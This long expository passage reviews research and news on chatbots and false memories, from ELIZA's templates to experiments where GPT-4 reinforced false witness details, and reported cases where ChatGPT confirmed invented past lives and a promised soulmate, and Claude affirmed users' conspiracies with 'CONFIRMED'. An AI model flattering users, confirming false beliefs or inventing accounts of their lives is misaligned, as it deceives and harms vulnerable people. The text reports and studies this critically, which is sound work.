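Also in 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. The best known of its scripts, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist.

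Weizenbaum made this choice because his program knew nothing about the world, which most kinds of conversation would quickly expose. But if a patient mentions a long boat ride and a psychiatrist says, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Dewey (2007), a psychology textbook, describes ELIZA as a satire of therapists who echo their clients too automatically. Rogers later complained about caricatures of his approach.

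The script was a list of keywords, each with patterns to match and templates for a reply. Given the sentence "My father hurt me," the program finds the keyword "my" and swaps the pronouns to get "your father hurt you". One pattern for "my" matches "your" followed by a word for a family member, and "father" is on the script's list of such words. The program then attaches whatever comes after that word, in this case "hurt you", to a template that begins "Who else in your family", which produces the reply "Who else in your family hurt you?"

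The program cycled through the templates for each pattern, so on another occasion the same sentence would have produced "Tell me more about your family". When it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, a user typed that her mother took care of her, and the program asked who else in the family did. That is a good question, but after "My father hurt me" the same template produces a leading one, because it presupposes that someone else hurt the user too. Lynn Price Gondolf's therapist made a similar leap from the uncle who had raped her to her parents. His leap came from a theory about her symptoms, while ELIZA's presupposition comes only from the word "else", which Weizenbaum had presumably written with ordinary family talk in mind.

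ELIZA could also reinforce certain topics. A user who mentioned a relative triggered a specific question, while one who mentioned the weather might get only "Please go on". Someone who wanted a livelier conversation would soon have learned to talk about family.

These faults are easy to correct, however, because the script is short enough for one person to read every template, work out what each would produce after a report of abuse, and delete the bad ones. An ELIZA with a careful script could introduce almost no content of its own.

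Users treated ELIZA as much more than a list of templates. Weizenbaum reported in 1966 that some were very hard to convince that it was not human. Ten years later he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could talk to it privately. Some psychiatrists thought that such programs could one day treat patients. These are anecdotes, but they alarmed Weizenbaum, who became a prominent critic of his own field. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a journal of psychiatry and law, opens with his verdict that no computer can be made to "confront genuine human problems in human terms".

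### From templates to composed replies

Like ELIZA, some recent therapy chatbots often follow prepared scripts. Mental health professionals helped design these tools, which include Wysa and the now defunct Woebot. The editorial contrasts them with general language models such as ChatGPT, which many more people use for support.

A language model bases its replies on the conversation so far and on patterns it learned from a large amount of text. That text includes plenty of popular psychology, such as the idea that the body remembers what the mind has buried. If the woman with the stomach ache described it to a language model, it might reply, "It sounds as though your body is holding on to something you had to push away." This is phrased as a reflection, but it adds a hidden event and a theory of why she can't recall it. She may not notice the additions, because the sentence begins as if it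 were only repeating what she said.

No one wrote that reply in advance, so it couldn't have been deleted from a script. Developers can instruct a model to reflect what users say and not interpret it, and they can test it on thousands of conversations, but they can't read every reply it might give. To check whether it introduces content, they therefore have to sample its conversations, much as Rogers studied recordings of his own.

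A language model can also reinforce what users say far more flexibly than ELIZA could, by adjusting how warm and interested it sounds in response to each message. Human approval influences how these models are trained, and one result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The editorial goes further and argues that companies train the models to give the replies most likely to keep people engaged, which is too sweeping because companies also train them to be accurate and safe.

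The same flexibility has advantages. ELIZA could only return the woman's question about her parents' house to her. A language model can explain that stomach aches have many causes and that it can't know what happened there. In a randomised trial published by Dartmouth researchers in 2025, people who used Therabot, a therapy chatbot that generates its own replies, had a significantly larger reduction in depressive symptoms than people on a waiting list. They also rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist, which could make them more receptive to its interpretations, right or wrong.

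## The MIT experiment with a chatbot that asked misleading questions

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on whether people accept a chatbot's false suggestions. The researchers, mostly from the MIT Media Lab but also including Elizabeth Loftus, showed 200 people a video of a robbery. A chatbot then asked some of them questions that contained false details about the robbery. Those who got feedback from a language model were wrong about these details more than a third of the time, compared with about a tenth for people who had not been questioned.

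### The robbery video

Participants watched two and a half minutes of silent security-camera footage of an armed robbery in a supermarket and could not pause it. They believed the study was about what happens when people see coverage of a crime. After the participants played a short game of Pac-Man, the researchers randomly assigned 50 of them to each of four conditions.

The control group answered no questions at this stage. A second group filled in an online survey of 25 yes-or-no questions. A third answered the same questions from what the researchers called an AI police chatbot, which followed a script and did not comment on the answers. The fourth group talked to a police chatbot that used GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, to respond to what they said.

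Five of the 25 questions mentioned something that was not in the video: a car, a knife, a backpack, a brown hoodie or a tattoo. One of them was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The question seems to be about the camera, so people can easily accept the car without thinking about it. A diagram in the paper illustrates the idea with a witness who sees a knife and later remembers a gun, but in the experiment the knife was the false detail.

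The researchers instructed GPT-4 to treat the false details as true. It responded to answers that agreed with them using phrases such as "in line with the evidence", and described answers that contradicted them as not fitting the evidence or what most people had said. The instructions also encouraged it to stress a detail's importance and add its own observations.

One participant typed only "yes" in answer to the question about the camera and the car. The chatbot replied, "Your answer is correct," and repeated the false detail. It added that the camera "likely captured crucial footage of the robbers' vehicle" and praised the participant's attention to detail as "commendable".

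Another participant was not sure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot said this did not match "the records we have", that a tattoo might have been hard to notice, and that only a small percentage of people had seen it. The participant later reported seeing the tattoo. Some of the retractors' therapists had also responded to doubt by explaining why the patient would doubt something that was true.

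After another game, everyone answered 25 new questions, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes). Chan and colleagues counted any answer above 4 about a false detail as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 participants answered the same questions again.

| Condition | Misled answers, same day | Misled answers, a week later |
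|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These are percentages of answers, although the paper sometimes describes them as percentages of users. On the day of the video, people in the GPT-4 group were wrong about an average of 1.8 of the five details, compared with 0.5 in the control group.

The survey and the scripted chatbot did not differ reliably in the share of misled answers, so putting the questions in a chat window seems to have mattered little. All three sets of questions introduced the same false content, but only GPT-4 reinforced it with comments, and this raised the share of misled answers by about ten percentage points over the scripted chatbot. The experiment did not separate the effects of the praise, the added details and the claims about other witnesses.

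Loftus described the effect in terms that apply beyond machines, telling The Atlantic, "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them." The Association for Psychological Science reprinted the remark in *Members in the Media*.

### After a week

Chan and colleagues emphasise that false memories in the GPT-4 group were just as common a week later. But false memories had become more common in the other groups. The rate nearly doubled in the control group, which no chatbot or survey had misled. Chan and colleagues suggest that people confused what they had seen with suggestions or with their own imagination. The first set of follow-up questions may have contributed, since someone who has been asked whether a robber had a tattoo may find the idea familiar a week later.

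By then, the only reliable difference was between the GPT-4 group and the control group. The gap of about eight points between the GPT-4 group and the survey or scripted chatbot groups could be due to chance. So there is only weak evidence that the language model caused more lasting errors than the survey did.

The GPT-4 group also scored highest for confidence in their false memories. On a scale from 0 to 3, they averaged 1.02 on the first day, compared with 0.48 in the control group. The survey and scripted chatbot groups each averaged just over 0.8, which was not reliably different from the GPT-4 group's score. After a week, the GPT-4 group averaged 1.12, reliably higher than the control and scripted chatbot groups.

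The confidence score for false memories may partly reflect how many false memories people had, not just how sure of them they were. Any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so an average below 1 must include zeros, presumably from people with no false memories. Confidence in true memories was similar in all four groups.

People who had used chatbots less were more easily misled, but so were people with more experience with AI technology in general. Chan and colleagues propose that knowing about AI does not necessarily make people aware of how chatbots go wrong. This may be right, but the analysis tested many characteristics at once, so I want to see the result repeated.

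People interested in crime investigations were also more susceptible. Age, gender and education had no significant effect, although the researchers had predicted they would. How trustworthy or empathetic participants found the AI made no detectable difference either.

### What the experiment can show

GPT-4 misled people because the researchers had told it to, so the experiment cannot show how often chatbots do this on their own. It shows what can happen when a chatbot confirms a mistake. Chan and colleagues point out that a sycophantic chatbot could confirm people's mistakes without being told to, although in this experiment the false details came from human-written questions.

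The study also had no human interviewer, so it can't establish that a chatbot is more misleading than a police officer who asks the same questions and gives the same feedback. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which confirming feedback from human interviewers increased false memories, and a study in which false information from a social robot influenced people about as much as false information from a human.

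The questionnaire does not separate remembering from believing. A participant told that police records mention a tattoo might reasonably answer 5 out of 7 without picturing one. Others may just have gone along with the chatbot. Many people in the Irish "lost in the mall" study believed the invented event without remembering it, and this questionnaire would have counted them as having false memories.

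Finally, the experiment tested memory for small details of a stranger's crime, not for events in the participants' own lives, such as being hurt by their father. The effect on personal memories could be smaller, because people know their parents far better than they know a robber's clothes, or larger, because their childhood memories are decades old.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that chatbots could help people, for example those with post-traumatic stress disorder, by creating positive false memories or weakening harmful ones, though they say this would need extensive ethical consideration. The proposal is surprising after the 1990s, when therapists harmed patients they sincerely meant to help.

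### Misinformation in ordinary conversations

In a follow-up study, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) introduced misinformation through a discussion instead of an interrogation. They gave 180 people an article to read. One group did nothing more with it. The other groups either read an honest or misleading summary or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot.

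Hedrih (2026) describes the method in more detail in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain. The chatbot used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and mixed false points with true ones. Participants then said whether each of 15 points, five of them false, had appeared in the original article.

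The misleading chatbot produced the most false memories. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih describes that increase as small enough to be due to chance. People who talked to the misleading chatbot also recalled the fewest true points, and were less confident about them than people in the honest conditions. In the robbery study, however, confidence in true memories was unaffected.

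Each condition had only 36 people, and the researchers tested them straight away. The task also tested whether people remembered where a piece of information came from. Someone can wrongly think a statement was in an article about Thai elections without a vivid memory of reading it.

But confusion about sources matters when people talk about themselves, and it can happen without a deceptive chatbot. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) tested 184 people who had produced some ideas and texts alone and others with AI. A week later, they often misremembered which were their own. Similarly, a user might forget that a chatbot first described her mother as controlling, and later tell her sister that she had always thought so.

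Pictures can have a similar effect. In another MIT Media Lab experiment, *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images or altered versions. Those who saw AI-generated videos of AI-edited images had about twice as many false recollections as those who saw the originals again. A chatbot that illustrates a user's vague childhood memory might add details that the user later remembers as real.

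These conditions were all designed to mislead. *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026) came closer to everyday use by asking 28 people to watch a 36-second video and then write a witness statement with GPT-4. The video showed a confusing incident in a shop, in which a person in a helmet enters, people collapse and a yellow liquid spills. Thirteen people used unmodified GPT-4. The other 15 used a version with instructions, taken from an eyewitness protocol, to ask open questions and avoid leading ones. If a witness mentioned a vehicle, for example, it could ask what colour the vehicle was, but not whether the vehicle was red.

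An hour later, both groups scored about 24 out of 50 on a memory test, but the people who had used ordinary GPT-4 judged the intruder more harshly. Only in the guided group did people who felt they clearly understood the incident also tend to remember it better.

The difference in judgement is intriguing because the groups did not differ in accuracy. A chatbot might also change how someone judges a parent without changing their memories of that parent. However, the study was tiny, and the groups differed significantly on only one of its four measures of interpretation. The study also had no group that wrote without GPT-4, so it can't show whether either version made memory better or worse.

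Sometimes the false memory comes from the user. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes a test for chatbots that keep notes about a user and draw on them in later conversations. The chatbot gets a question about an invented memory that conflicts with the information it has about the user, such as whether it remembers the user telling it about that event. A sycophantic chatbot may say yes and add to the story, which would seem to corroborate the false memory.

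### Language models as interviewers

If a language model can follow instructions to mislead people, it may also be able to follow instructions not to. Researchers have tested this in simulated interviews with child witnesses. Under the detailed guidelines for such interviews, the best questions are open invitations, such as "Tell me what happened." Directive questions, such as "Where were you?", are also acceptable. Interviewers should limit yes-or-no questions and avoid suggestive questions, such as "He hit you, didn't he?"

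In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of an adult and a child playing a game. ChatGPT-3.5, an earlier model than GPT-4, then wrote the questions for 40 of the children, and an assistant read them aloud. Untrained university students interviewed the other 38. The model and the students received nearly identical instructions, which included always trying to use open questions.

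Only 29% of ChatGPT's questions and 27% of the students' were of the recommended kinds, and most questions in both groups were closed. ChatGPT asked just one fully open question across all its interviews, compared with 27 from the students. Sun and colleagues' conclusion that the model was competent at following best practice therefore seems generous.

The model asked about half as many questions as the students and obtained a similar number of distinct correct details. The children also gave fewer false details in its interviews, though not fewer per question. Asking fewer questions may be an advantage in itself, because each one is an opportunity to suggest something.

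*Large Language Model (LLM) and Human Performance in Child Investigative Interviewing* (Järvilehto, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of newer models. In the first, GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's open model Llama 2 wrote the next question for each of 100 excerpts from real interviews about suspected abuse. Sixty people with a background in psychology and 60 others did the same for some of the excerpts. The models first received the same instructions as the humans, then a version adapted for the models.

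| Who wrote the questions | Open invitations | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 5.4% | 31.4% |
| Other people | 4.7% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, same instructions as the humans | 10.2% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, adapted instructions | 67.8% | 3.7% |
| Llama 2, same instructions as the humans | 0.5% | 74.1% |
| Llama 2, adapted instructions | 18.0% | 4.9% |

With the adapted instructions, GPT-4 Turbo wrote far better questions than the psychologists. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the researchers revised the instructions for the models but not for the people, and the psychologists were not trained interviewers. But the instructions did make a large difference, raising the share of the model's questions that were invitations from one in ten to two in three.

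In a second, harder test, GPT-4 Turbo conducted 16 interviews in Japanese with simulated children, who often said they did not know or changed the subject. Only 33% of its questions were of the recommended kinds, compared with 71% for professionals who had received feedback on earlier practice interviews. The figure was 44% for both professionals and students without this feedback.

The model was easily drawn off topic. When one simulated child said that she loved anime, it asked what she had been watching, and they ended up discussing the penguins in *Madagascar*. It obtained an average of 1.6 relevant details per interview, while the professionals with feedback obtained 5.4. It also elicited few wrong details (0.4 per interview, compared with 2.3 for professionals without feedback), perhaps partly because off-topic conversation rarely touches on the facts of the case.

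When a simulated child did not know an answer, the model sometimes said that it was fine not to talk about it, and moved on or stopped. A police interviewer who did this could miss real abuse. The same response may be much better for an adult who wonders about forgotten abuse, because a chatbot has no case to investigate, and many of the retractors' memories began when someone pressed them for details.

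Neither study gives a separate rate for suggestive questions, which matter most here. Järvilehto and colleagues left them out of the excerpt test because judging whether a question is suggestive often requires knowing what came before it. In the live interviews, they counted suggestive questions together with questions that were only too long or repetitive. One of their examples of a double question asks whether a child is ever touched by the teacher while playing soccer. This is a leading question unless the child had already mentioned touching, and the model had been instructed never to ask leading questions.

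Adults may also say more to a model than to a person. In *Can AI interview?*, Anna Rogers and Hjalmar Bang Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 students to a text interview with either a trained but non-expert person or a small open model with 7 billion parameters. The model asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. That is useful for social research, but a longer conversation also gives a careless interviewer more to misinterpret. The study did not measure whether the questions were leading.

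Apart from this small model, whose age is unclear, the systems in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024. Newer models are better at following instructions, so they can probably ask better questions. The findings about misleading feedback are likely to hold for longer, because they depend on how human memory works.

But good questions solve only part of the problem. In all the interview studies, the model asked the questions, whereas someone who wants to understand their past usually asks the chatbot what their feelings mean. A model that interviews well can still give that person an answer it has no evidence for.

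## ChatGPT users who were given a new account of their lives

In the spring of 2025, journalists began to report on people who came to believe extraordinary things during long conversations with chatbots, most often ChatGPT. Many of these beliefs were about God, physics or government surveillance. Some were about the user's own life, and three of those cases resemble what happened to therapy patients in the 1990s. The evidence for the three cases ranges from chat transcripts to a single remark made at lunch.

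### The babysitter

The only one of the three cases that involves a recovered memory is also the worst documented. It appears in *People Are Losing Loved Ones to AI-Fueled Spiritual Fantasies* (Klee, 2025), which Rolling Stone published on 4 May 2025. A 41-year-old woman called Kat told the magazine that she and her second husband had agreed to base their marriage on "facts and rationality". By 2022 he was using AI to write texts to her and analyse their relationship, and later he seemed to be on his phone all the time, asking the AI philosophical questions. They separated in August 2023.

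In February 2025 Kat got him to meet her at a courthouse, and they then went to lunch. He made her turn off her phone because he feared surveillance. He said he was statistically the luckiest man on Earth and knew astonishing secrets. He also said AI had helped him recover a repressed memory of a babysitter trying to drown him when he was a toddler.

Klee reports nothing about the memory beyond that remark, which comes from the man's ex-wife recalling a conversation a few months earlier. Klee does not name the chatbot, quote any of the man's chats or mention any corroboration. The man may have asked the chatbot to look for hidden memories, the chatbot may have suggested one, or he may have told it about something he already half remembered. The host of KQED's *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, a podcast on which Klee discussed the case, says the man told his wife he had survived several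 near-death experiences, so the drowning may have been part of a longer story. His other beliefs are a reason for caution about the memory, but they don't show that it is false.

Klee's article also mentions a woman who confronted her parents about her childhood "on advice and guidance from ChatGPT", according to the husband she was divorcing. He said this made a strained relationship worse, but he didn't say what she accused them of. The Royal College of Psychiatrists would have wanted a psychiatrist to help her think through the consequences first.

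### Micky Small

Micky Small's case is much better documented, because she shared her transcripts with two news organisations. Small is a southern California screenwriter in her fifties who believes in past lives and had been using ChatGPT to work on screenplays. In *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026), published by NPR, she recalls that in spring 2025 ChatGPT suddenly told her it had been with her "through lifetimes" as her scribe.

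CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* begins the story slightly differently. Small asked ChatGPT how long they had been working on stories together. It said a year and a half, but added that it thought they had been "building worlds" for much longer, and she wanted to hear more.

Small was soon spending more than ten hours a day with the chatbot, which called itself Solara. It told her that she had been an Egyptian priestess and a French cabaret singer. It also said that in 1949 she had owned a feminist bookshop with her soulmate, whom she had known in 87 previous lives. NPR reported that the chatbot said she was 42,000 years old, while CBS reported at least 12,000, perhaps because it gave different figures on different days.

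ChatGPT also promised that she would meet this soulmate, Aven, just before sunset on 27 April at a coastal nature reserve. Small visited the reserve beforehand and could not find the bench ChatGPT had described, so ChatGPT moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. She waited there in a black dress until after dark. By her account, ChatGPT then dropped the Solara persona and apologised for leading her to believe that something would happen in real life, but later resumed the persona and said that Aven was not ready. It sent her to a Los Angeles bookshop at exactly 3:14 pm on 24 May, and again nobody came.

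The transcripts confirm the most important parts of this. NPR quotes the message that set the first meeting and a later one in which ChatGPT wrote, "I led you there twice." CBS quotes ChatGPT's assurances that Aven was real and brushed her teeth like anyone else. The account of how it began rests mainly on Small's memory. She insists that she never asked for role play or stories about past lives, and she may well be right. But she had spent a year and a half inventing characters with ChatGPT, and if it drew on that work, it may have been continuing to write fiction.

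Neither report says that Small remembered any of her earlier lives, so she had a false belief about the past rather than a false memory. Part of that belief formed much as the retractors' beliefs did. She kept asking whether the story was real, and each time ChatGPT told her it was. "After a while it gets to feel real," she told NPR.

Small stopped believing ChatGPT's account after about two months, while most retractors took years. One reason may be that ChatGPT had made predictions she could test by going to a beach and a bookshop. After both failed, she went back through the transcripts to find out what had happened. If ChatGPT had told her only about 1949 or her childhood, she couldn't have disproved it by going to an appointment.

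### Chad Nicholls

Chad Nicholls, a 50-year-old from Ohio with a background in coding, asked ChatGPT for parenting advice in the spring of 2025, and the conversation moved on to his own childhood. Harrison Dupré reports in *Was This the Moment That AI Psychosis Began?* that Nicholls grew up in an abusive religious community, which he has described as a cult, and left it as a young adult. He told ChatGPT about this. Nicholls is no longer religious, but he says that as he used ChatGPT more, it took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth.

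At first this seemed to help. Nicholls told CBS that the chatbot wrote to him in a motherly tone, and that he thought he was healing "for the first time ever". Then it told him that he was teaching it empathy by sharing his experiences, and that he had discovered a new way to train AI. He spent the next six months and a lot of money trying to build a free chatbot for other people with trauma. He slept about four hours a night and withdrew from his family.

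All of this is Nicholls's own account. Neither outlet quotes his chats or suggests that he recovered a memory or that his childhood differed from his description. If his account is right, ChatGPT changed what his childhood meant to him. He had left the community behind as a young man, and now what he had suffered there was the basis of an important discovery. This is close to de Rivera's narrative model of the retractors, in which an unhappy person and a willing helper work out a story together.

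Nicholls began to doubt the story when he saw a television report about Allan Brooks, a Canadian. ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had invented a revolutionary kind of mathematics. Some retractors also first recognised their own situation in a report about a stranger. Nicholls, Brooks and Small are now all members of the Human Line Project, which runs support groups for people with such experiences. Members can compare their stories, which may make those stories more alike, as with the false memory societies.

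### How training on approval produces agreement

Chatbots can become sycophantic without anyone intending it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual way of training a chatbot. After a language model has learned from its training text, people compare or rate its replies. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these judgements, and then adjust the chatbot so that the preference model scores its replies highly.

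Suppose a user asks whether her sister was always jealous of her. The chatbot could reply that it sounds like jealousy and that she deserved better, or it could reply that it has heard only her side and ask what her sister did. Many people would prefer the first reply. If enough of them do, the preference model learns to favour agreement, and so does the chatbot. The ratings are made when people read a reply, so they don't capture how a user feels a year later if she has stopped speaking to her sister.

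In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. One user showed how easily the new version would validate the statement "Today I realized I am a prophet." OpenAI soon withdrew the update. According to Klee, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In May, OpenAI added that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and that the company had not noticed the problem before release.

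The update can explain little of these three cases. Kat's ex-husband told her about the babysitter in February, about two months before the update. Small's conversations with ChatGPT about past lives also seem to have begun before it, and ChatGPT sent her to the bookshop more than three weeks after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. The ordinary versions of GPT-4o also had a reputation for flattery, and OpenAI retired the model in February 2026.

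There is some evidence of the same problem in Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, examined conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, make the user's moral judgements or take over the user's personal decisions. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe signs more often than to conversations in general. In a separate test, a preference model trained to value helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes favoured riskier replies over safer ones.

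People who rate a conversation may not be typical, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some people may truly want to defer to a chatbot. But the recovered memory patients also thought well of their therapists at the time, so a client's satisfaction is poor evidence that an interpretation is true.

### Guesses that become premises

A chatbot bases its replies partly on its own earlier ones. If it makes a guess and the user doesn't object, the next reply draws on that guess, and the text may no longer show that it was a guess.

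Suppose a man asks why he panics when someone stands close behind him in a queue. The chatbot says this sometimes comes from feeling trapped as a child. He replies that he doesn't know, but that his mother used to leave him with the neighbours. The chatbot then refers to "how frightening it was to be left there", although he hasn't said that he was frightened. Twenty messages later he asks why he has never been close to his mother, and the chatbot answers that she left him with people who scared him.

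Sharma and colleagues found that beliefs often grow this way. They examined 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In most groups of these, the distortion increased as the conversation went on. Typically the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. In one group, this went on for 30 to 50 exchanges or more, with Claude writing "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" as users described ever larger conspiracies against them. Claude rarely made things up outright. Much more often it agreed with what the user already believed or gave precise answers to unanswerable questions.

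Conversations in which Claude judged other people's behaviour or made decisions for the user usually stayed at about the same level. The difference makes sense because a user can ask for ten separate verdicts on a boyfriend's texts, whereas one explanation of the past tends to lead to another.

A long conversation may be a symptom as well as a cause, since people absorbed in an idea keep talking about it. But Klee said on the KQED podcast that OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards weaken over long exchanges. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard-affiliated hospital, told CBS that many of the bad outcomes followed prolonged use, with thousands of messages.

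### From a passing remark to "as you know"

A user could once escape a chatbot's bad guess about them by starting a new conversation. Stored memory makes that harder, because the chatbot saves notes about the user and draws on them in later conversations. On 10 April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT could now also refer to all of a user's past conversations.

Small told CBS that many people's delusions began with this change. Harrison Dupré describes two husbands who talked by telephone and found that their wives' trouble with ChatGPT had started at about the same time. These impressions are worth taking seriously, but the sycophantic update came out in the same month, and people looking back on a disaster naturally search for the day it started.

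*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of ChatGPT's saved notes, provides firmer evidence about what ChatGPT records. In one example, a user wrote, "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." This was probably true, but ChatGPT had inferred it from the request; the user had not said it.

The same step can do more harm when the subject is a parent. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for help with a birthday message and mentions that she never knows what to say to her father. The chatbot saves a note that she has a distant relationship with him. Three months later, she asks why she goes quiet in meetings. It answers, "As you know, you grew up with an emotionally distant father, so authority figures may still make you feel that you won't be heard."

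She had said only that a birthday message was hard to write. The note recorded this as a fact about a relationship, and the later reply restated that as a fact about her childhood. The words "as you know" present this as something she said herself. She is unlikely to remember exactly what she typed three months ago, and people easily forget which ideas came from an AI. She could look up the old conversation, but she has little reason to. Dorri and Zwick (2025) argue in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships* that a chatbot in this position becomes the "authoritative narrator" of everything it and the user have discussed.

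Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users to compare the notes it saves with what people tell it. The users requested their data from OpenAI under European data protection law and donated it. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 notes in total for 65 of them. It created 96% of these notes without an explicit request to remember, forget or save something.

About half the notes (52%) contained psychological information. Most of this was about what the user wanted, such as a preference or a goal, but 14% of the psychological notes were about emotions and 11% were about beliefs. According to one note, a user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. According to another, a user feared failure, especially over major career decisions.

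The notes were mostly faithful. GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated 77% as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had written and 14% as logical inferences. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%. Some of those may have been accurate, because GPT-4o did not have access to files that users had uploaded. If all of them were wrong, that would be about 185 notes, or roughly three for each person who had any. Many of these would be as trivial as the note about Nirvana.

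Dash and colleagues also report that 84% of the notes are directly grounded in the user's own text. But this figure measures how many of a note's words also appear in the user's history, which includes earlier notes. When they compared notes only with the message that prompted them, the overlap was 47%. A longer history will contain more of the same words, but they also think earlier notes may influence later ones. If so, one mistaken note could make another look well supported.

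The audit didn't cover what ChatGPT did with its notes afterwards. *OP-Bench* tested this step with other models and memory systems, and some of its questions were about invented memories. On a scale where 100 means always resisting the false memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 without stored memory and between 22 and 27 with it. Three other models scored 26 to 37 without stored memory and fell to between 14 and 27 with it. The comparison slightly favors the models without memory, because a model with no notes can easily say that it doesn't remember.

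The same research suggests why notes have so much influence. The memory systems retrieved notes even when they were irrelevant to the question, and the models gave the notes more than twice as much weight as the question, after allowing for length. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, had a similar experience with ChatGPT. Harrison Dupré reports that Del Rosario mentioned his divorce while planning a holiday, and that for months afterwards ChatGPT kept bringing unrelated conversations back to his marriage.

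### Remembering with a machine

In *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people and chatbots can form false memories and beliefs together. She thinks it is misleading to describe such cases as a machine giving false information to a person. Her argument starts from distributed cognition, the theory that people do some of their thinking and remembering with the help of objects and other people. In a well-known example, Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease, writes a museum's address in a notebook and looks it up when he needs it. Some philosophers say that the notebook is part of his memory.

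Osler replaces Otto's notebook with a chatbot. Otto asks it for his favourite places in New York, and the list includes the Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art, which does not exist. If the chatbot shows him a generated picture of himself there, he may come to remember visiting it in sensory detail. Osler attributes the error to the whole process of remembering, which includes both Otto and the chatbot.

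A chatbot can also build on a false belief that the user already holds. Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told Sarai, his Replika companion, that he was an assassin, and it had replied that it was impressed. A diary could have stored his plans, but Sarai also responded as another person might, and people rely on each other to confirm what is real. Couples who reminisce together confirm each other's memories but can also correct them, whereas Sarai had no knowledge of its own with which to correct Chail.

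This is a philosophical argument, not a finding. Otto's museum is imaginary, and Chail, whom doctors judged to be psychotic, did not recover a memory. It also may not matter much whether a false memory belongs to the user and chatbot together or to a user who accepted a suggestion, because memory researchers already held that people build their memories partly from what others tell them.

More usefully, Osler argues that making chatbots less sycophantic may not solve the problem. A chatbot's only information about a user's family comes from the user. If someone asks Claude how to recover an inheritance that their mother has hidden in a Swiss vault, Osler says, it accepts the story and suggests hiring a lawyer. Better fact-checking would not help, because there is nowhere to look up whether the mother hid it. But a chatbot can avoid endorsing a story without checking it. The psychiatrists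 of the 1990s knew just as little about their patients' families, and their rules required them to take a report seriously without prejudging whether it was true.

### Chatbots as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and asked them questions that therapists ask people about early experiences, relationships and failures. The "therapist" was reassuring and never suggested that anything bad had happened.

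Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT all told stories of distress about their training. Gemini compared its first training, on huge amounts of text, to "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once". It described the people who later rated its answers as strict parents, and said that safety testers who tried to trick it had gaslit it. Grok traced a lingering caution to its "early years". ChatGPT described shame about its mistakes. Claude repeatedly declined the role, said that it had no feelings or inner experience, and turned the conversation back to the person asking.

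Khadangi and colleagues then ran 525 more sessions with the three models that had accepted the role. In one experiment, they compared four interview styles and ended each session with a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 0 to 21. In people, a score of 10 or more suggests at least moderate anxiety.

| Interviewer's style | Average anxiety score | Sessions scoring 10 or more |
|---|---|---|
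| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, reframing each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral, structured | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining to discuss feelings | 0.0 | 0% |

The models recognised the questionnaire in every session, so a failure to notice the test does not explain why their answers differed. The scores show how strongly a listener's manner can influence whether a model describes its history as an injury. They do not show whether a model feels anxious, and Khadangi and colleagues do not claim that they do.

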